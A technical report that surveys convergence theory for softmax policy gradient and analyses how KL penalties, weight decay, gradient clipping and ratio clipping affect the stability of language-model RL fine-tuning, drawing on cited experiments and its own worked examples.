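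If the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions and no reward exceeds R in absolute value, then no sampled update exceeds R in absolute value either, so the noise has bounded variance at every z. The sum of the noise terms a(n)M(n+1) therefore converges with probability one, whether or not the iterates stay bounded. The drift terms a(n)h(z(n)) are all positive, so their sum either converges or goes to infinity. If it converged, z would approach a finite limit, where the drift is positive. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the drift terms would then have an infinite sum too, which is a contradiction. Hence z goes to infinity and p to 1.

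However, the policy converges slowly with tapering steps. With steps of 1/(n+1), a million updates cover about 14.4 units of time, and for D = 1 a noise-free run from z = 0 would reach only p = 0.91.

### The rate with exact gradients

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/t for any number of actions when the algorithm knows the average rewards. The gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during the run. If the policy starts out uniform over K actions, c is at least 1/K.

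The proof does not bound the logits. Each update raises expected reward by at least a constant times the squared norm of the gradient, and this norm is at least c times the shortfall δ. Each update therefore reduces δ by at least a constant times c²δ², so δ falls like 1/t. This argument requires 1/c to stay bounded. It does, because the best action's probability is positive at every update and, by an earlier theorem, tends to 1, so it stays away from zero.

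Mei and colleagues show that this rate cannot be improved for learning rates of at most 1, because the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

The constant c can be very small. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If they are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the policy first shifts towards the second action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

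### Sampled rewards and constant learning rates

Usually the algorithm doesn't know the average rewards, so it samples an action and observes a reward r. It then adds (1 − p)r times the learning rate to z if the action was the better one, or subtracts pr times the learning rate if it was the worse one.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the 1/t rate still holds with a constant step size. A constant step normally leaves a permanent error, as it did for the drift −(x − x*), where the noise variance was the same everywhere. Here the noise fades as the policy converges. In the two-action model, the expected square of a sampled update is at most p(1 − p)R², which is R²/D times the drift, so the noise variance goes to zero as the drift does.

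That result requires a sufficiently small step size, and the threshold depends on unknown features of the problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence to the best action with probability one for every constant learning rate, if the rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. Standard theory does not cover large learning rates, because an update can then lower expected reward on average.

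The policy could get stuck on a bad action and never sample another. Suppose it keeps sampling the worse action and receiving a reward of 1. Each update lowers z by ηp, where η is the learning rate, so after n updates p has fallen only to about 1/(ηn). These probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability one the policy eventually samples the better action. If each update instead lowered z by a fixed amount, p would fall exponentially, the probabilities would have a finite sum, and the policy might never sample the better action again. *Small steps no more* describes this failure for two faster methods, natural and normalised policy gradient.

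The general proof uses bounded logits to reach a contradiction:

1. Suppose that, from some update onwards, the policy samples only action i. With probability one, the probabilities of the other actions then have a finite sum over the run.
2. Every logit's total movement is at most a constant times such a sum, apart from finitely many early updates, so all the logits stay bounded.
3. Bounded logits keep every action's probability above some positive constant. The policy would then sample every action infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition.

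At least two actions must therefore keep appearing. With only two actions, z always increases in expectation, and these expected increases eventually add up to more than the accumulated noise.

The policy can take a long time to converge. With a learning rate of 20, sampling the worse action once with a reward of 1 moves z from 0 to −10, which leaves the better action with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

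### When actions share parameters

The theorems so far give each action its own logit. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study bandits in which action a has a feature vector φ(a) and its logit is φ(a)·θ. They again prove convergence to the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate. The average rewards must be distinct, and the features must satisfy a further condition. For any action i, and any actions j and k with lower average rewards than i,

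(φ(i) − φ(j))·(φ(best) − φ(k)) ≥ 0,

with strict inequality if i is the best action or if j and k are the same.

The expected update is a sum over pairs of actions. When action i is better than action j, their term moves θ along φ(i) − φ(j). The condition ensures that this movement does not lower the best action's logit relative to action k's (own explanation). The condition always holds when every action has its own logit.

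One of their counterexamples has rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). The weights (1.5, 1) reproduce the rewards exactly, but from some starting points the policy never converges to the best action, even with exact gradients and at any learning rate. At θ = (−3, −1.2), for instance, the logits are −24, −12 and −7.2, so the policy almost always takes the worst action. The updates mainly raise the second action relative to the third by moving θ along (0, 4). This lowers the best action relative to the third, since (0, 4)·(6, −1) = −4. The policy converges to the second action, and the differences between logits go to infinity just as they do in a successful run (own calculation), so growing logits are not evidence that the policy is converging to the best action.

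Lin and colleagues also obtain a rate for any constant learning rate, but it is weaker than 1/t. The shortfall averaged over T updates eventually falls like ln(T)/T, while the shortfall at individual updates may oscillate or plateau.

### A KL penalty makes the optimum finite

Now add a KL penalty of weight b, as in fine-tuning. If the reference has logit difference z_ref, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to z is p(1 − p)(z − z_ref), and the drift becomes

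h(z) = p(1 − p)[D − b(z − z_ref)].

The bracket is zero at the finite equilibrium z* = z_ref + D/b, and every solution tends to it. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for many states and actions. The optimal logits minus the reference logits equal the actions' long-run values (including future penalties) divided by b, up to a constant in each state.

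For D = 1 and z_ref = 0, a penalty weight of b = 0.5 puts the equilibrium at z = 2, where the better action has probability 0.88. With b = 0.04, the equilibrium is at z = 25, where the worse action has probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A run may never get near z = 25. If it starts at z = 0, then after a million units of time z is about 13.1 with b = 0.04 and 13.8 with no penalty.

The next table compares drifts for D = 1 and z_ref = 0. In the last column, a weight-decay term of −0.01z replaces the KL penalty.

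| z | Reward only | KL penalty, b = 0.5 | Weight decay, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.00018 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −2 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.20 |

The pull from the KL penalty contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the push from the reward. At z = 20 the bracket is −9, but the factor is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A policy that had reached z = 10 would need about 6,400 units of time to return to z = 5, and from z = 20 it would need about 57 million. The KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, and it rises by only 0.0005 between z = 10 and z = 20. The return times assume that the algorithm uses the exact gradient of the penalty, and estimating it from sampled responses raises further problems.

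As z grows, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially while the bracket grows only linearly, so h_inf is still zero. The Borkar–Meyn criterion therefore fails, even though every solution converges to a single equilibrium. Adding weight decay at rate w gives h_inf(z) = −wz, which makes the origin asymptotically stable, so the theorem applies. But weight decay pulls z towards zero, where both actions are equally probable, regardless of which action is more probable under the reference model. In the table's example, the equilibrium with weight decay is at about z = 3.3.

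In their 2020 paper, Mei and colleagues also analyse an entropy bonus, which for a fixed set of actions is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. With exact gradients, the gap between the regularised objective and its maximum shrinks exponentially with time. The proof depends on a lemma showing that every action's probability stays above a positive constant, which keeps the differences between logits bounded.

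Exponential convergence can be slow. Near the equilibrium of the two-action model, the distance to z* shrinks exponentially at the rate bp(1 − p), with p evaluated at z*. The rate is about 0.05 per unit of time for b = 0.5 but only 6 × 10⁻¹³ for b = 0.04.

### Noise on a flat landscape

With sampled gradients, the lemma about action probabilities may fail because noise can push the logits far out. Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021), in *Beyond Exact Gradients*, attribute this to the shape of the objective. An objective to be maximised is coercive if it tends to minus infinity whenever the parameters go to infinity, and a softmax objective with an entropy bonus is not coercive. In their two-action example, with rewards of 2 and 1 and a bonus of weight 1, the objective peaks at about 2.31 and levels off at 2 as z goes to infinity (own calculation). Where the objective is this flat, noise can dominate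 the gradient.

The entropy bonus also adds to each sampled reward a multiple of −log π, a term that has no upper limit for rare actions. Ding and colleagues show that the variance of their gradient estimate still stays bounded, so the gradient tends to zero with probability one under the Robbins–Monro conditions and with small enough steps. But the gradient vanishes at infinity as well as at the optimum, and the standard theorems rule out escape to infinity only by assuming that the iterates are bounded.

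They therefore use two phases. In the first, large batches keep the updates close to the path that exact gradients would follow. That path stays in a bounded region, so with high probability the iterates do too, and they arrive near the optimum. The objective is more strongly curved there, so the second phase can use small batches and step sizes that shrink like 1/t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within ε of optimal, and the number of samples grows roughly like 1/ε².

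Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some of the constants in the theorem are exponential in properties of the problem and that the bounds may not be tight. For their two-action example, with a uniform starting policy and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a first phase of more than 10^11,000 updates (own arithmetic). The theorem proves that a suitable schedule exists, but the schedule it gives is too long to run.

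If the steps taper, boundedness alone is much easier to prove in the two-action model. The sum of the noise terms a(n)M(n+1) converges because their variance is bounded. Above z* the drift points down, so apart from one overshoot, only noise can push z higher, and that noise has a finite sum. The same holds below z* with the directions reversed. The iterates are therefore bounded with probability one, even though the criterion fails. The argument appears to extend to several actions and states, because the entropy bonus gives the logit of any sufficiently rare action an upward drift. But it doesn't limit how long a run can stay on the plateau, which could be impractically long.

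### Making the penalty stronger far out

With finitely many actions, the KL divergence is bounded, so the penalty levels off. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) considers continuous actions, for which the KL divergence can grow without limit. Its policies have log-densities linear in the parameters, with features g(s, a) for state s and action a. One of its two main conditions is that the actions that maximise u·g(s, a) have total probability zero under the reference, for every state s and every direction u in parameter space. As the parameters grow, the policy concentrates on these actions, so its KL divergence from the reference goes to infinity.

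The penalised objective is then coercive and never gets worse along the exact gradient flow, so the parameters stay bounded. If the features can also represent the long-run values of every policy, up to a term that depends only on the state, the shortfall shrinks exponentially. This extends the 2020 result beyond finite tables of states and actions, but the parameters stay bounded for a different reason.

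For example, let the action a be a number between 0 and 1, with a uniform reference and a policy density proportional to exp(θa). For large θ, the KL divergence is about ln θ − 1, which grows slowly but without limit. Its pull on θ is about −b/θ. At θ = 20 with b = 0.5, this is −0.025, more than a million times the pull in the two-action model at z = 20. The pull still vanishes as θ goes to infinity, so h_inf is zero here too (own example).

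Some ordinary features violate the condition. Chen and colleagues give an example with piecewise-linear features on the interval from 0 to 1. In one direction of parameter space, every action in the middle third is a maximiser. As the parameters grow in that direction, the policy spreads evenly over that third and the KL divergence levels off at ln 3, about 1.1. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so its KL divergence also levels off and this argument for boundedness does not apply. The theorem also assumes exact gradients in continuous time, so it does not cover noise.

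Labbi and colleagues keep the finite action set but replace softmax with a function based on Tsallis divergences. Under this function, an action's probability falls as a power of its logit's distance below a normalising constant. With Tsallis parameter 1/2, an action whose logit is 20 below that constant keeps 1/121 of its reference probability, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁹ under softmax (own arithmetic). They also add a penalty based on the same divergence and confine the parameters to a region that is easy to project onto. In that region, the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall from the optimum. The method gives guarantees for the final policy when gradients are sampled, and it also covers softmax with an entropy bonus. The bound on the number of samples needed is exponential in some properties of the problem for softmax but polynomial for the Tsallis version.

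### What a network with shared weights changes

A language model computes the logits for all prompts from the same weights, so training on one prompt affects the others. Suppose that two prompts share a single weight w, with logit differences of w for the first and 0.1w for the second. The reference has w = 0, the penalty weight is 0.5, and the first prompt has D = 1. At w = 20, the first prompt contributes only about −2 × 10⁻⁸ to the gradient for w. The second prompt has a logit difference of only 2, so its policy still gives both actions substantial probability. If its two actions earn equal rewards, its KL penalty contributes about −0.01 to the gradient. The second prompt therefore pushes w back down, while the first has almost no effect on it.

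The second prompt can also have the opposite effect. If the reward for its better action is 3 higher than for the other, its optimum is at a logit difference of 6, which requires w = 60. Training then pushes the first prompt's logit difference far past its optimum of 2, and almost nothing opposes this once w is large (own examples).

The growth of z also depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient ascent, z grows more slowly as the gradient shrinks, and the proofs for sampled rewards rely on this slowdown to keep the policy exploring. Adam rescales the gradient, which cancels much of the slowdown. With exact gradients, D = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient ascent takes z from 0 to about 1.9 in 1,000 updates, while Adam with averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.95 takes it to about 9 (own calculation). Under Adam, the other action's probability falls almost exponentially with the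 number of updates, as it does under normalised policy gradient. The guarantees for sampled rewards do not cover Adam, and a policy trained with it could stop sampling an action before the rewards show that the action is better.

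## Gradient clipping, weight decay and ratio clipping in language-model fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune language models rely on gradient clipping, weight decay and, in PPO and GRPO, ratio clipping, and do not normally project the weights onto a chosen set. Of these three methods, only weight decay can bound the weights over an infinite run, and it does so only if something else limits the size of each update.

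### Gradient clipping limits one update

When the norm of a batch's gradient g exceeds a threshold C, gradient clipping multiplies g by C/|g|, which reduces its length to C and keeps its direction. With plain gradient steps of size a(n), update n moves the weights by at most a(n)C, and the whole run moves them by at most C Σ a(n). The Robbins–Monro conditions make that sum infinite, so clipping alone gives no bound on the weights over an infinite run.

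Clipping prevents explosions caused by overshooting. In the cubic example, with drift −x³ and a step of 0.1, clipping at 1 moves the first iterate from 5 to 4.9 instead of −7.5, and later iterates continue towards zero. But if the drift itself points outwards, clipping only slows the escape. In the two-state Q-learning example, with drift 0.8w and a step of 0.1, the weight still goes to infinity with clipping, but a weight that starts at 1 reaches only about 11 after 100 updates, compared with about 2,200 without clipping (own arithmetic).

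Clipping can also move the point where the algorithm settles. Suppose the data are 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so their mean is 1, and the algorithm estimates this mean by moving towards each sample. Clipping at 1 removes most of the influence of the rare large samples, so the average update is zero at about 0.11 instead of 1 (own calculation).

Adam divides by a running measure of gradient size, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves its updates almost unchanged. If the clipping threshold is so low that clipping shortens every gradient, halving the threshold therefore makes almost no difference. Clipping then mainly gives every batch a gradient of the same norm, so that a batch with an unusually large gradient cannot dominate Adam's averages (own remark).

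### Weight decay bounds the weights, but slowly

Decoupled weight decay, the form in the AdamW optimiser, shrinks each weight directly and leaves the gradient alone:

x(n+1) = (1 − ηλ)x(n) + ηu(n).

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the decay rate and u(n) is the optimiser's update before multiplication by η. The right-hand side is a weighted average of x(n) and u(n)/λ. If u(n) never exceeds U in size and ηλ is at most 1, then

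|x(n)| ≤ max(|x(0)|, U/λ)

for every n (own derivation). This holds on every run, whatever the noise and even with a constant learning rate, so it satisfies the boundedness assumption of the ODE method.

The limit on u(n) is essential. With drift 0.8w and a decay rate of 0.1, plain gradient steps leave a net drift of 0.7w, so the weight still diverges. Clipping at 1 with the same decay keeps the weight below 10. Adam already limits its updates to about 1 per coordinate under a steady gradient, and to the 1.17 or 7.3 calculated earlier in the worst case.

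In a typical fine-tuning run, the small learning rate and the length of the run confine the weights far more tightly than weight decay does. With updates of at most about 1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay rate of 0.1, decay limits each weight to a magnitude of about 10, or about 73 with the worst-case update of 7.3. Decay takes about 1/(ηλ), or ten million, updates to have much effect. A run of 1,000 updates can move a weight by only about 0.001, and decay shrinks the weight by 0.01% over that run. For a weight of 0.02, the pull from decay is 1/500 of the largest ordinary update. These calculations are this report's own.

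Tiny changes to individual weights can still change the policy a lot. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of 4,000 inputs of size 1. If every weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum, the logit rises by 4, which multiplies the odds of that token by about 55 (own example).

### Ratio clipping starts afresh with every batch

Ratio clipping places no limit on the weights. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, and let A be its advantage. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the token's contribution to the gradient as

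A · r · ∇log π,

except that it is zero once r has left the clipping interval (here 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction that A favours.

A zero gradient does not move the policy back toward the limit. One large update can move r well past the limit, and updates for other tokens can push it further because all tokens share the same weights. The upper limit never applies to tokens with a sampling probability above about 0.83, because r cannot reach 1.2 without the new probability exceeding 1 (own remark).

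After each batch, the updated policy becomes the new sampling policy and r returns to 1, so departures can accumulate across batches. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of 50 batches, it grows about 9,100-fold, enough to go from 0.0001 to 0.91. The limit also applies to each token separately. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more probable, no token comes near the limit, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more probable (own arithmetic).

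### A bounded region that is too large to help

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, analyse reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a response earns 1 if an automatic check finds it correct and 0 otherwise. Their theorems assume that the score, the gradient of a response's log-probability, has norm at most G and is Lipschitz with constant L. They note that both conditions hold for transformers on any closed and bounded set of weights, and that in practice weight decay and gradient clipping keep the weights in a bounded region during fine-tuning.

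The remark is correct for an infinite run if decay is on and the updates are bounded, but the resulting region is much too large for the theorems to be useful. This is because the constants G and L must hold throughout the region, and the guaranteed safe step size falls roughly as 1/G². If a logit is the product of ten weights and each may be as large as 10, its derivative with respect to one of them can reach 10⁹. The safe step would then be of order 10⁻¹⁸ (own example).

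A short run stays in a much smaller region, with or without the two devices. Suk and Duan's longest run had 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If each step was one Adam-type update that moved each weight by at most the learning rate, no weight moved by more than 0.015 in total (own calculation). They don't give a decay rate or a clipping threshold in their description of the runs.

### Aligned updates that drive success to zero

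Bounded updates are not necessarily safe, even when this theory's assumptions hold. For one prompt, let J be the probability of a correct response. Suk and Duan define the gradient gap as the average score over correct responses minus the average over incorrect ones. The gradient of J is this gap times J(1 − J), which generalises the factor p(1 − p) in the two-action model.

Each update is η times a direction w of norm at most 1, so its length is already bounded, as it would be under gradient clipping. The alignment Δ is the inner product of w with the gradient gap. If η is at most 1/(2√L), the log-odds of success, ln[J/(1 − J)], change by Δη, with an error of at most (L + 8G²)η². The error shrinks faster than Δη as η decreases, so a small enough step increases the probability of success J whenever Δ is positive.

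Their Theorem 1 adds up these changes. Let M be the sum of Δη over the updates with positive alignment. If every η is also at most Δ/(2(L + 8G²)), with no movement when Δ is negative, then after K updates

J(K) ≥ J(0)/[J(0) + (1 − J(0))exp(−M/2)].

A policy that starts with a success rate of 0.2 is guaranteed at least 0.40 once M reaches 2 and 0.97 once it reaches 10 (own arithmetic). The theorem also covers stagnation. If M and the sum of squared steps both stay finite, J stays below some level short of 1. (The printed formula for this level lacks a minus sign in its exponent, which the preceding line of the proof contains.)

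Theorem 2 shows that steps can be too large even when Δ stays above a positive constant Δ₀. In the theorem's example, J falls at every update and tends to zero for constant steps between 60Δ₀/(L + G²) and 1/(2√(L + G²)). On the same kind of problem, a constant step below Δ₀/(2(L + 8G²)) makes the failure rate shrink exponentially.

Suk and Duan call the threshold sharp, and it is sharp in how it scales with Δ₀, L and G, but the constants in their two theorems are far apart. For L = G = 1 and Δ₀ = 0.01, the theorems guarantee convergence for steps up to about 0.00056 and show collapse for steps from 0.3 to 0.35. They do not settle what happens in between, a 540-fold range (own arithmetic).

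A small example shows how an aligned update can lower the success rate (own construction). Suppose one correct answer has logit c and two wrong answers have logits s and −s. At s = 0.5 and c = 0, the success rate is 0.31. An update that moves s to −0.5 and lowers c by 0.1 reduces the log-odds of success by 0.1, because it overshoots and the two wrong answers swap logits. The alignment implies a rise of 0.36 instead, because at the starting point reducing the more probable wrong answer helps more than the fall in c hurts. The next update moves s back to 0.5 and lowers c by another 0.1, so the log-odds fall by 0.1 again. After 100 updates the success rate is about 0.00002. One tenth of the first step, in the same direction, would have raised the log-odds by 0.03.

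Suk and Duan attribute the danger of overshooting to variation among wrong answers. To second order, the change in log-odds includes the term η²(Var_correct[w·score] − Var_wrong[w·score]), where the variances are taken over correct and wrong responses. They expect wrong answers to vary more than correct ones in real language models, which would make this term negative. The two-action model has only one correct and one wrong answer, so both variances are zero and this kind of overshooting cannot occur.

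They also describe Theorem 2 as showing collapse under perfect update directions, which is too strong because alignment requires only a positive inner product with the gradient gap. In the small example, the exact gradient would raise c, so the collapse depends on a direction that is partly wrong. The token-level version of their proof likewise uses updates that slightly lower the logit of the token in correct answers. Theorem 2 is therefore compatible with *Small steps no more*, which shows that softmax policy gradient converges for bandits at any constant learning rate.

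Weight decay does not prevent the failure in this example either. If each update also shrinks s and c by 1%, c settles at −10 and s keeps swinging between about 0.5 and −0.5. The parameters are then bounded, but the success rate stays near 0.00002.

### Response length, and experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model

In a token-level version of the same analysis, the safe step size is roughly inversely proportional to response length. GRPO's effective step scales the same way because GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, lacks this scaling.

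Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its steps can become too large at high success rates. Suk and Duan find that its effective step is proportional to √(J(1 − J)), where J is the success rate, while the safe step is proportional to 1 − J. The ratio of the effective step to the safe step therefore scales with √(J/(1 − J)), which rises from 1 at J = 0.5 to 3 at 0.9 and about 10 at 0.99 (own arithmetic). They suggest that this is why training often stalls below a 100% success rate. The comparison assumes plain gradient steps, and Adam's rescaling would weaken the link between J and the step size.

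The theory was tested by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. Each step used 4 prompts, with 4 responses per prompt.

| Training problems | Steps | Learning rate | Longest response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 |
| DAPO-17k (competition mathematics) | 1,051 | 10⁻⁶ | 2,048 |
| DeepScaleR (competition mathematics) | 733 | 10⁻⁶ | 2,048 |

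They held out 20% of each dataset, measured accuracy on it averaged over five attempts, and plotted that accuracy against the accumulated alignment M. In all three runs the plot resembled the theoretical curve. This is modest support for the theory, because M can only increase, so any run whose accuracy improved would show a rising curve. They also estimated the alignment from GRPO's gradient using a formula from the theory itself. Most importantly, they used only one learning rate per dataset, so the experiments did not test whether a larger step causes collapse.

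In a simulated problem with 100 actions and shared parameters, success at a single step size rose quickly in some contexts but did not improve in others, where the shared update was poorly aligned. A learning rate that is safe for one prompt can therefore be too large for another.

### Training without ratio clipping

Zhang and colleagues tested what ratio clipping contributes by removing parts of the GRPO objective. In the gradient, the ratio r corrects for samples that came from an earlier policy, and the clipping rule uses r to decide which contributions to set to zero. Most of their runs trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each batch had 128 prompts with 8 responses each, and the standard setting was two updates per batch.

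| Objective | Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the correction factor | 2 | Stable for 300 steps, with slightly slower improvement |
| GRPO without clipping | 2 | Unstable within 300 steps |
| Dr. GRPO without clipping | 2 | Stable for 300 steps; final reward 0.73, against 0.74 with clipping |
| Neither ratio nor clipping, in the style of an earlier method called GPG | 2 | Collapse within about 120–180 steps in both runs |
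| GRPO | 1 | Collapse within 800 steps |
| GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.001 | 1 | Reward falls to zero near step 900 |

The runs with one update per batch are fully on-policy. The policy being trained is the one that produced the samples, so the ratio is always 1 and the clipping rule never takes effect. Reward improved and then collapsed, while the KL divergence from the reference model grew large. A similar run with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model also deteriorated sharply late in training.

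The Dr. GRPO result shows that training can work without clipping for at least 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates, since Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages when nearly all responses in a group get the same reward. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the wrong answer has an advantage of about −2.6 in GRPO and −0.875 in Dr. GRPO (own arithmetic).

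These policies all collapsed while every weight stayed very close to its starting value, so none of the collapses required large weights. The runs used AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay rate of 0.1, as in the earlier calculation. If each update is at most about 1 per coordinate before scaling by the learning rate, a weight can move by at most about 0.00036 over 180 steps of two updates each, and by at most about 0.0009 over 900 single updates. Decay shrank the weights by less than 0.01% in both cases (own calculation).

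### Which updates cause the damage

Zhang and colleagues instead propose likelihood gating, which excludes any response whose tokens have a geometric-mean probability above about 0.86 under the current policy. It does not use the ratio, so it also works with one update per batch, where it kept training stable for 800 steps.

Two further tests show that it matters which responses are discarded. Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Discarding high-probability responses only when their advantage was positive also led to collapse. The harmful updates therefore include those that penalise high-probability responses. Such a penalty applies to every token of a failed response, including the correct ones.

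Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than these tests. They prove that changing an outcome's probability p by a small amount δ changes the KL divergence by at least about

δ²/(2p(1 − p)),

which grows as p approaches 0 or 1. For δ = 0.01, this minimum is 0.0002 at p = 0.5 and 0.0026 at p = 0.98. But when a logit difference changes by a small amount d, the probability changes by only p(1 − p)d. Substituting this for δ gives p(1 − p)d²/2, which is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at the extremes (own derivation). The explanation therefore depends on updates that change probabilities, rather than logits, by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues argue that Adam makes update sizes insensitive to gradient size, but this evens out the movements of weights and does not make the changes in probability equal.

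*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives another explanation of why negative advantages are dangerous. It compares PPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to raise the probability of target tokens. The supervised loss, −log π, is convex in the logits, and its gradient shrinks as the target becomes more probable. PPO's clipped loss is not convex in the logits, and its gradient can grow as training reduces the loss.

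The effect appears in the two-action model (own calculation). Suppose a token has probability 0.9 at sampling time and an advantage of −1. If p is its current probability, the loss is p/0.9, and the slope of the loss with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p)/0.9. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.72, where ratio clipping takes effect, the slope rises from 0.10 to 0.22, so each update makes the next one stronger until clipping stops them. In fully on-policy training, ratio clipping never takes effect, and the expected update grows over successive batches until p reaches 0.5. This could help explain why high-probability responses with negative advantages caused trouble in the gating experiments.

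The paper proves that if the logits change almost linearly with the weights between the current model and a nearby near-optimal one, a gradient step on a convex loss never points away from the near-optimal model. Training can still succeed without convexity. For example, expected reward in the two-action model is not concave in the logit difference, but its gradient always points towards the better action and policy gradient converges.

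In the paper's comparison, PPO's gradient norm was steady for about 6,000 steps, then began to oscillate. The probabilities of sampled tokens then dropped, entropy (a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability) rose sharply, and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell. The timing fits the explanation but does not show which change caused the others.

The proposed remedy sets a target for each logit, equal to its value under the sampling policy plus A/β, where A is the advantage and β is the weight of a KL penalty towards that policy. It then fits the model to these targets with a convex loss. On MATH500 with Qwen-2.5-3B, the best variant scored 61.4% compared with 55.4% for PPO, and the paper reports steadier gradients. However, the new method had more information in that comparison because it also used advantage estimates for every token in the vocabulary. A variant with advantages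 only for sampled tokens still beat PPO by 48.8% to 41.3% with a smaller model. The target moves with each new sampling policy, so even perfect fitting would let the logits grow without limit over a long run (own remark).

### Gradient clipping and KL penalties in *Kevin*

If growing gradients cause some failures, clipping them should help. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, tried this while training the reasoning model QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. They used a form of GRPO in which the model revises each program over several turns. They took two gradient steps on each batch of samples, with ratio clipping between 0.8 and 1.28 and no KL penalty.

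Longer training made QwQ-32B produce repetitive nonsense. The model normally begins its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it started using odd variants such as "Okay Amigos". The share of responses without the normal opening started to rise around step 48, and nonsense appeared about 15 steps later. Ratio clipping was active throughout but did not prevent the failure.

Baronio and colleagues then clipped the gradient norm at 0.05 and divided every response's loss by the same constant instead of by its own length. Together, these changes delayed the nonsense until step 100. Baronio and colleagues did not report separate results for each change, so the improvement may not come from clipping alone. Dividing by a response's own length weakens the penalty on each token of a long failed response, which favors long, repetitive answers. A constant divisor removes this advantage (own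 explanation).

They had first tried KL penalties with weights of 0.001 and 0.01, which slowed learning without improving stability. In the two-action model with a reward difference of 1, the equilibrium logit difference would be 1,000 and 100 above the reference, respectively, so these penalties would do little to stop the policy from becoming nearly deterministic (own calculation). Stronger penalties might still work. Zhang and colleagues report that a sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilised the objective that had collapsed within 180 steps, although a strong penalty also limits how far the policy can move from the reference model.

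## Rapid growth of KL divergence in RLHF, and which KL penalties pull the policy back

Developers use the KL divergence from the reference model both as a penalty and as a warning sign, and they often say that a failed run's KL "exploded". The divergence is still finite in such a run if responses have a maximum length. If the reference gives every token a probability of at least one in a billion, the limit is about 20.7 nats per token.

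A KL divergence explodes when it grows fast. Summing it over tokens can make modest changes look large. If the per-token divergence averages 0.02, the total is 20 for responses of 1,000 tokens. The policy's responses are then about 485 million times as probable under the policy as under the reference, measured by geometric mean. If responses double in length, the total doubles to 40, even if the per-token average stays the same (own arithmetic). The weights may barely change while the divergence grows, as in the collapsed GRPO runs described earlier.

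### Adaptive penalties and the first reports of failure

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. They found that runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted the weight during training to steer the divergence towards a target. Their controller computes

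e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

and changes the logarithm of the penalty weight in proportion to e. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements this method: the weight rises when the measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below.

The clip stops one noisy measurement from changing the weight drastically, but it also slows the response when the divergence really is too large. A divergence 20% above the target and one at ten times the target raise the weight equally fast. If the largest increase is 2% per update, the weight takes 35 updates to double (own example).

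A penalty can also be too strong. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried a range of fixed weights and had people rate the responses. Weights of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and weights of about 0.01 and 0.02 gave the best. An adaptive weight can become too large during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an experiment in which PPO started with a weight of 0.05 and its reward began to drop midway through training. The paper attributes the drop to the penalty, which grew until it dominated the reward because the policy had moved far from the original model. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but its KL divergence was much higher.

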